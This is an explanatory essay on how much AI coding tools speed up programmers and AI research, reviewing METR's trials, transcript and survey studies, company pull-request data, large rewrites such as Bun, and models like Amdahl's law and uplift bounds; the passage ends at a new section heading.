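A programmer who finishes a task with AI has no record of how long it would have taken without AI. Any claim that AI makes people ten times as productive depends on that time, which someone has to determine by experiment or estimate. Experiments on real programming work have mostly found multipliers between about 0.8 and 1.5, while estimates have ranged from 1.5 to 100.

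### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

By early 2025 several experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, pointed out weaknesses in them. In the experiment behind Copilot's "55% faster" claim, developers wrote a very basic web server, which is unlike most of their work and probably similar to many examples in the AI's training data. Studies of real work found that output rose by 14 to 51 percent, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before merging). AI can raise all three counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code than necessary and people may split one change into several.

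Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, therefore fixed the tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 bug fixes, new features and other jobs from open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. They earned $150 an hour and reported their total working time, including any corrections that reviewers asked for. The change in time was

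S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and the multiplier is 1/(1 + S).

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, a speed multiplier of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent (1.32), and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent (1.25). Economists had predicted a 39 percent cut and machine-learning experts a 38 percent cut, both multipliers of about 1.6.

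The developers thus overestimated their own multiplier by a factor of about 1.5. They did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they could not compare the two times for the same task.

The trial is out of date as a measure of current AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that more than half of them had never tried. They also knew their projects very well, like the maintainers who were 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, so an explanation that saves a newcomer an hour might have saved them nothing. But their mistaken beliefs still matter, because many later multipliers rest on what people believe about their own work.

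Measuring lines of code per hour would have hidden the slowdown. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, looked at the ten developers in the trial who completed tasks under both conditions. Their changes contained roughly 1.8 times as many new lines of code when they could use AI (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.6). If those tasks took about 1.2 times as long, the developers wrote about 1.5 times as many lines per hour with AI but finished fewer tasks per hour. This is a reason to be cautious about figures such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person.

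### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial using newer AI. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks, and this time METR paid them $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Time with AI | Multiplier | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
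| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% less | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the later intervals include 1, so chance could explain the apparent speedups, and neither interval comes close to 10. But METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because of which participants and tasks dropped out of the trial.

A growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and they tended to be those who expected the most from it. If they were right about their gains, the average gain among those who stayed understates the gain for developers overall, but the first trial gives reason to doubt that they were right. The pay cut probably also drove some people away, so a refusal doesn't always reflect how useful someone finds AI.

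Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks to the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that they estimated would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in 2, so the trial couldn't record any of these apparent tenfold speedups.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a multiplier of 1.9. If the developer withholds the long task from a trial, the trial will measure a multiplier of 1.

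Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish them when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People are most likely to abandon the longest jobs, which would make work without AI look quicker than it is and again lower the multiplier.

The effect of running several AI agents at once is harder to predict. A developer who starts an agent on one task often works on something else while waiting. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the first task makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the minutes spent typing instructions makes it look faster, because that leaves out the effort of switching between tasks. Differences in quality can also skew the result in either direction. With AI, some developers wrote more tests and documentation than they would have by hand, which took extra time but may have been worthwhile, and others may have accepted worse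 code.

METR judges that the estimates are probably too low and are only very weak evidence of how much AI's help has grown. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to find out how far off they could be. TFD calculated a time saving of 6 percent over the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5 percent on the other tasks, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the best cases in the data, the saving rose to about 20 percent, a multiplier of 1.25.

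That correction is deliberately generous, but it can use only gains the trial recorded. If many of the missing tasks are like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20, even TFD's best cases provide little evidence about them.

### The transcripts of seven METR employees

Because trials had become so difficult, METR tried a cheaper method, developed by its researcher Amy Deng. Seven of METR's technical staff had left 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of their work with Claude Code. For each person and day, Deng calculated

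time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng used the transcripts to measure the time spent with AI, dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. For the time without AI, GPT-5 read a condensed transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results. It was instructed to exclude failed and abandoned work, as well as the time people spent setting up the agents.

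The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trial had assigned tasks one by one, so it may have missed part of the gain from running several agents at once. But the extra agents may have been doing less important work.

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive these people were. One reason is that people hand AI the tasks it is good at. The same selection had the opposite effect in the second trial, which lost those tasks, while the transcripts consist mostly of them. The factor also covers only the hours spent with AI. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours with Claude Code and then spends four hours in meetings has done 20 hours of work in 8, a multiplier of 2.5.

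People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Of eight pull requests that one employee reviewed, three and a half were work of this kind, and they made up about 47 percent of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Counting all those hours as savings assumes the employee would otherwise have spent them.

GPT-5's time estimates are probably too high as well. Deng compared them with 34 estimates by staff members. The two were typically within a factor of 2 or 3 of each other, but GPT-5's were usually longer. Its estimates were for an experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would be quicker. When Deng asked several staff members to estimate their own speedup on particular days, every answer was below the calculated factor. If GPT-5's estimates were three times too long, the factor of 13 would fall to about 4.

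The measure of time spent with AI can also be wrong in either direction. A programmer who reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the total, which inflates the factor. One who types a single message and then leaves adds ten minutes, which lowers it. Deng did not test how these errors balance out. The method can probably distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not from a fourfold one.

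### Asking 349 people

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their managers. The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, three differently worded questions produced medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, since AI makes it tempting to do quick jobs that matter little.

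One of the value questions asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of last month's value they would have delivered without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent, which is a reason to doubt the precision of such estimates.

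The sample wasn't representative either. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains. The staff could also have overreacted to that result, or their work could have been different.

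Seven respondents claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value measures, and METR examined each case.

- Two had public work that METR could inspect. It was confident that both had overstated their gains, at least as far as anything visible from outside could show.
- Two described abilities of AI agents that METR found hard to believe.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value.
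- The last two gave too little information to judge.

METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims. Seven people are too few to rule out tenfold gains elsewhere, and outsiders often can't see a company's most valuable work. But METR started with the people most convinced they had such gains.

Self-deception of the size METR measured in 2025 would not fully explain the survey's results. If the respondents overestimated their speedup by the same factor as the developers in METR's study, about 1.5, the median would fall from 3x to 2x and a claim of 10x to 6.7x, both still above 1. The error may have changed since then, because people now have more experience with AI but also use it in more complicated ways.

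### Counting pull requests

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, but the units of output they count may have changed in meaning. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, comes from Microsoft and followed tens of thousands of its engineers from January to April 2026, when many started using Claude Code or GitHub's similar Copilot CLI. Those who did merged an estimated 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, a multiplier of 1.24. The gain lasted all four months, so it wasn't just a novelty effect.

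The engineers chose whether to use the new tools and weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They had also had access to other versions of Copilot for years. The 1.24 is therefore the gain from adding newer AI to older AI, and the gain over no AI could be larger. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. Comparable studies with direct records of AI use found increases from a few percent to over 60 percent.

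More pull requests can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* reports that, in May 2026 data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Counting only what each developer merges would leave out these increases.

The count becomes even less trustworthy once it is a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. An engineer at such a company can reach the goal by splitting every change into two pull requests.

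Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by estimating the effort behind each pull request. It applied Deng's idea to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and its 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each person on each day.

| Quarter | Days of work by one person | Judged at 12 hours or more | Judged at 24 hours or more |
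|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer working by hand can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have contributed on those days. How much the share of such days grew depends on the starting point. It rose fourfold from the spring of 2025, when it was based on only two days, and almost twelvefold from the following summer.

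Dividing these estimates by the hours worked gives a productivity multiplier. For an engineer who works eight hours, 24 hours of output is a multiplier of 3, and a tenfold day would need 80 hours of output. In the latest quarter, three quarters of the days were below 12 hours, or a multiplier of 1.5. Some of those days may be underestimated, because the engineers also review code, attend meetings and write software that isn't public. The estimates are also rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI regards them as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

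### A year's work in eleven days

The largest multipliers of 2026 come from single projects. In September GitHub reported that it had rewritten the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, the work took about 14.5 weeks and the AI cost roughly $120,000. GitHub's promotion credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". The engineer, Stephen Toub, drove the project, but colleagues built the parts that connect it to other software and reviewed the work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took 128 pull requests and that the team kept releasing new versions of the product throughout.

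Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Nobody would have tried it by hand, so the time it would have taken is unknown. Any multiplier therefore has to be based on an assumed human time, such as a year or two for a team.

In calendar time, that would be a multiplier of 3.6 to 7.2. The labour multiplier also depends on the assumed team size. A team of five would have spent 5 to 10 working years on the project, or 18 to 36 times one engineer's 14.5 weeks. If four colleagues each gave a quarter of their time to the real project, its labour doubles and the multiplier falls to between 9 and 18.

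The other well-known case is Bun, a program for building and running JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the language Zig into Rust. A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), states that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, used up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year. One can calculate several multipliers by comparing his estimate with the reported figures.

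| What is compared | By hand (estimate) | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time until the code was merged | 3 working years | 11 days for one person | about 100 |
| Calendar time until the code was merged | 1 year | 11 days | 33 |
| Cost, if a developer costs $200,000 a year | $600,000 | $165,000 for AI | 3.6 |
| Calendar time until a stable release | 1 year | at least 106 days | at most 3.4 |

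The last row depends on when the job counts as finished. Sumner's team merged the new code on 14 May, but *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found no new stable release by 27 July. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed. On 17 August, 106 days after the work began, Sumner was still promising a release for the next day.

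Relying only on that row would be unfair, because a rewrite by hand would also have needed testing after the code was merged, and Sumner's year may not include that testing. Some users had the new version early, including Anthropic, which was running Claude Code on it by July. The old tests had all passed on six platforms before the merge, and the team says it has fixed the 19 faults that appeared afterwards.

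Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and the team works there, as Sumner disclosed on the project's blog (Bun (2026)). But the estimate isn't absurd. Sumner spent a year writing the first, smaller version of Bun alone and without AI. Even if the translation would have taken one working year instead of three, the multiplier for engineers' time until the merge would still be 33, so a tenfold saving on that part of the work seems hard to dispute.

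Rewrites are unusually favourable to AI, however, because the AI can check its work against the original program, as it can in the MirrorCode tasks.

### Do trials now miss the largest gains?

A sceptic can point out that multipliers have tended to shrink when someone checked them. Developers who felt 25 percent faster were slower, METR couldn't confirm any of the tenfold claims in its survey, and the time-savings factor of 13 was an upper bound. The sceptic would conclude that a person who reports 10x probably remembers a few spectacular successes and forgets the hours spent checking and fixing the AI's work.

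The opposite reading is that trials have stopped measuring the work on which AI helps most. The first trial asked developers to break up any task longer than two hours, so it could not have included anything like the Bun rewrite. The second lost some of the keenest AI users and many of the tasks best suited to AI. The AI it tested is also out of date, and newer models can complete much longer tasks.

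The second reading is right about individual projects, but it doesn't support a tenfold claim about someone's whole job. Suppose AI speeds up the tasks in a trial by a factor of 1.2 and does the missing tasks instantly. The overall multiplier reaches 10 only if the missing tasks would have taken 88 percent of the person's working hours without AI. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority. A minority of tasks can take up most of the hours if they are long enough, so the true multiplier could well be 2 or 3, but 10 would require an extreme case.

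A newer kind of trial avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a language model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI.

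The pilot compares two AIs and has no group working without one. On this task, people with Fable 5 would be ten times as fast as people without AI only if Opus 4.6 already made them 5.6 times as fast, and the pilot can't show whether it did. The pilot also uses only one task, speeding up code, which is scored by a clock and may suit AI better than most research does.

METR has also looked for the effect in a whole organisation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell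 to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean a multiplier of about 1.8 from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The baseline is Anthropic's own earlier pace, when its researchers were already using AI, so a comparison with no AI would probably give a higher figure.

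## Why does a tenfold speedup on some tasks give a smaller gain overall?

People at Anthropic merge about eight times as much code as they used to, yet METR found the company's models improving only about twice as fast as before. Part of the gap arises because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose AI makes half of someone's work ten times as fast. In an eight-hour day, that half drops from 4 hours to 0.4, while the other half still takes 4. The day's work now takes 4.4 hours, which is 1.82 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other half would still take 4 hours, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2x.

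This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. In general,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

where s is the share of the original time that the faster tasks took, and g is how many times faster they have become.

| Share of the original time | Overall speedup if those tasks become 10 times as fast | Overall speedup if they take no time |
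|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, describes an economy in which a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If the company's mix of work stayed the same, AI would have to make all of it ten times as fast, or do nine tenths of it instantly. The essay mentions Amdahl's law and gives an example from Anthropic, where engineers produced so much more code that human review became a bottleneck. But companies can work on their bottlenecks. At Anthropic, Claude now checks every proposed change before it is merged, so AI speeds up some of the reviewing too.

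The share s must be a share of working time before AI. If someone now spends 4 hours of an 8-hour day on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, those tasks would take 40 hours by hand. The whole day's work would take 44 hours instead of 8, a multiplier of 5.5. "AI makes half my work ten times faster" can therefore mean a multiplier of 1.82 if the half was measured before AI, or 5.5 if it was measured after. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that neither figure is generally the true gain, because people change how they spend their time.

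### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice they tend to do more of whatever has become quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, therefore distinguish three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks took, divided by the time the same tasks take with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time that their present tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
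- Value uplift is the worth of what they produce with AI, divided by the worth of what they produced without it.

Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours a task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ the number of times a person does it before and after AI arrives. Then, adding over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

and, under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

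METR gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33. Value uplift can't be lower than this, because the engineer could have done a third more of every task and would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much.

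The new tasks would have taken 12 hours by hand instead of 8, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value can't be higher than this. Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new workload in 8 hours, for two thirds of the value. The engineer preferred to do four documents and four pull requests, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one.

Value uplift falls between these limits, depending on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), as METR supposes, that value rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. The table adds METR's example of a fivefold speedup and the result of the same calculation for a tenfold speedup.

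| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |

The choice of measure hardly matters when the speedup is small, because the limits are close together. But with a tenfold speedup, the same day's work could support a claim of 1.8x, 3.2x or 5.5x, depending on the measure.

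The overall gain depends on how far pull requests can replace documents. If every pull request needs its own document, extra pull requests are useless and the gain stays at 1.82, as in Amdahl's law. If pull requests can replace documents completely, the engineer can stop writing documents, which were half the tasks, and produce ten times as much overall.

The inequality assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people divide their time in the most valuable way. METR acknowledges that the second assumption may fail, since people act on how much they believe AI helps, and the developers in its 2025 trial were wrong about that. Large enough mistakes could reverse the order of the three measures.

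In 1924, A. A. Konüs established that the true change in the cost of living lies between two estimates. An estimate based on what a household bought last year (the Laspeyres index) overstates how much more money the household needs, because it can switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. An estimate based on this year's purchases (the Paasche index) understates it. METR's version of this result uses hours instead of prices, and AI reduces the hours some tasks take.

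### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks can be much higher than value uplift when people take up work they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In Cunningham's comparison, AI makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. Someone who then buys the Cadillac hasn't saved the difference in price, because they would otherwise have bought the Toyota.

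Cunningham gives the example of someone who spends 5 minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take 8 hours by hand. Counted by how long the same work would take without ChatGPT, the person now does about 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day. If they did almost no literature reviews before, however, the speedup on their old mix of tasks is close to 1x, which means almost no gain. The true gain could be anywhere from nothing to a doubling, but the person's earlier choice to skip the reviews suggests it is closer to nothing.

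*Formal Uplift* describes one author's similar experience with personal apps. He began making them with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. This cut months of effort to minutes, but the gain in value was modest because he had rarely thought an app worth the effort before, even with earlier AI tools.

Kwa reports that people at METR now generate diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa reasons that if AI turns 25 hours of work into one, and someone chooses that work over an hour of ordinary work, the result should be worth at least the ordinary hour. Each of the 25 hours is then worth at least 4 percent of an ordinary one. This again assumes that people choose sensibly and don't just enjoy watching the agent build things.

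A Cadillac task can still be valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says such work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes didn't save anyone four years, but customers do benefit from having fewer errors.

Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report large gains while national statistics show modest ones. They also affect how to interpret METR's transcript study, because its time-savings factor is a form of uplift on new tasks. Respondents to METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value, which also fits the inequality.

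### Does eight times as much code mean eight times as much research?

The eightfold figure comes from *When AI builds itself*. Code merged per person per day at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times its earlier level in the second quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

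In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate the real gain. The quantity of interest was researcher uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. Kwa started by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI doesn't help with anything except code, and that researchers used to spend half their time coding. The simplest economic model of two inputs, called Cobb-Douglas, is

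research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that people spend on code, here 0.5. Each doubling of code then multiplies research by √2, or 1.41. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Amdahl's law can't describe this case and would give a different answer, because it assumes that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, and coding took half their time, even instant coding would let them only double everything they do, so they could not produce eight times as much code.

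Cobb-Douglas is only one possible model, so Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when two inputs are useful only together, like left and right shoes, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model, and very large when one input can simply replace the other, like butter and margarine. If g is the speedup per hour of coding, U the researcher uplift and M the increase in code, then

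U = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 and solving for the other two gives these results.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding once it is quick, so AI would have to make coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That speedup would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup would explain the eightfold increase. Kwa considers the top row implausible because researchers at Anthropic surely spend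 more than 3.5 percent of their time on code.

The stability is also partly luck. For σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to

(ln M)²/2 − ln M

This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close. If people merged 50 times as much code, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 for a σ of 0.5 and 13.5 for a σ of 2, so the method would be less informative for larger gains.

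The result depends much more on the share of their time people used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and admits to substantial uncertainty. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 30 percent and 4.3 if it were 70 percent.

### Wordier code and less useful code

Kwa also considered the case where AI speeds up routine code more than the important code that an experiment depends on. In one version of the model, researchers spent half their coding time on each before AI. AI then makes routine code about 23 times as fast to write and important code only 2.8 times as fast. Much of the extra output is routine, so researcher uplift falls to 2.5. Other plausible divisions give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

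The wordiness of AI-written code could lower the figure further. If AI lengthens code at Anthropic as much as it did in METR's 2025 trial, by a factor of roughly 1.8, eight times as many lines contain only about 4.4 times as much real code. Researcher uplift would then be around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, but AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. However, people who no longer have time to read the code may not notice it getting longer.

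Some of the code may hardly matter for research. Anthropic also builds products, and if the people who work on those have gained the most, its research has sped up less than the average. Researchers may also write more code because coding has become more fun.

Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush accepts that individual researchers could plausibly have an uplift of 2, but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. He pointed out that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5 times. In the Cobb-Douglas model, that is an uplift of about 1.6.

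AI may also help with work other than code. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Kwa may well be right that the uplift exceeds 2, but Rush's assumptions are no less reasonable, and only Anthropic has the code that could show who is right.

### Faster researchers and faster research

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. A researcher who thinks of ideas three times as fast still has to wait for machines to test them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a rough rule for combining the two in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026):

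pace of research = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so three times the labour and three times the computing would triple the pace. If only labour changes, Kwa's 2.83 becomes

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. An exponent in that range would turn 2.83 into a research multiplier between 1.4 and 2.1.

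Even this isn't the pace at which AI models improve, because companies also make them better by spending more computing power on training. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to that and two thirds to better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, a research multiplier of 1.77 becomes

(2/3) × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.5

Eight times the code therefore yields 2.8 times the researcher output, 1.8 times the research and 1.5 times the progress. Reasonable people dispute the assumptions behind every step, but each step makes the gain smaller.

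### What would a true fourfold gain imply?

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains than Kwa calculated. When Claude Opus 4 was among the company's strongest models, employees reported a 50 percent productivity gain. In the April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, technical staff's estimates of their uplift compared with no AI had a geometric mean of around 4x. Anthropic estimated that the effect on overall progress was below 2x, and that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift staff reported.

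Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the 4x was real in the strictest sense, meaning that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every employee did four hours' work in each hour. He estimated the true figure at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If he became convinced of a true 4x, he would expect AI to replace human programmers at a leading company in about 1.3 years instead of 4. By his rule, a true 4x would make research 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

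He also pointed out that people can mean different things by "4x productivity".

- The company is as productive as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- It is as productive as if it had four times as many people. This is worth much less, because a larger staff can't speed up steps that have to follow one another.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is uplift on new tasks, so it includes every Cadillac task.

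The system card didn't give the survey question. *When AI builds itself* later described a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, whose median estimate was also about 4x. They were estimating the effect on their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording is closer to old tasks than to new ones, so accurate answers would tend to understate the gain in value. But the answers may be inaccurate, and Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question covered.

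Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree even more about how much researcher uplift it takes to double AI progress. Greenblatt's rule gives about 5x, and by his account the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives around 8x. Anthropic's "order of magnitude" implies about 40x. If progress rises as a power of uplift, a doubling at 40x means an exponent of only 0.19, and a true fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 40x uplift would speed up progress more than fivefold, though he doesn't rely on the rule for increases above about 30x. Anthropic hasn't published the reasoning behind its figure.

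The company gave a practical reason to doubt that individual productivity translates directly into progress. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. On closer inspection, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

Anthropic's models were already improving faster in April. On the company's own capability index, the recent trend was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where it divided the two periods. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, based on interviews and technical details that it did not disclose.

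Seven months later, METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's baseline as the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times that pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI's contribution at 1.7x. Kwa's similar figure of 1.77 covers only research and uses data from before July, so the match may be a coincidence.

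The distinction between researcher uplift and progress matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as a threshold. In early November the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. A company that measured progress in lines of code would have crossed such a threshold long before, since code per person had more than doubled by the end of 2025.

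### From 100,000 conversations to the whole economy

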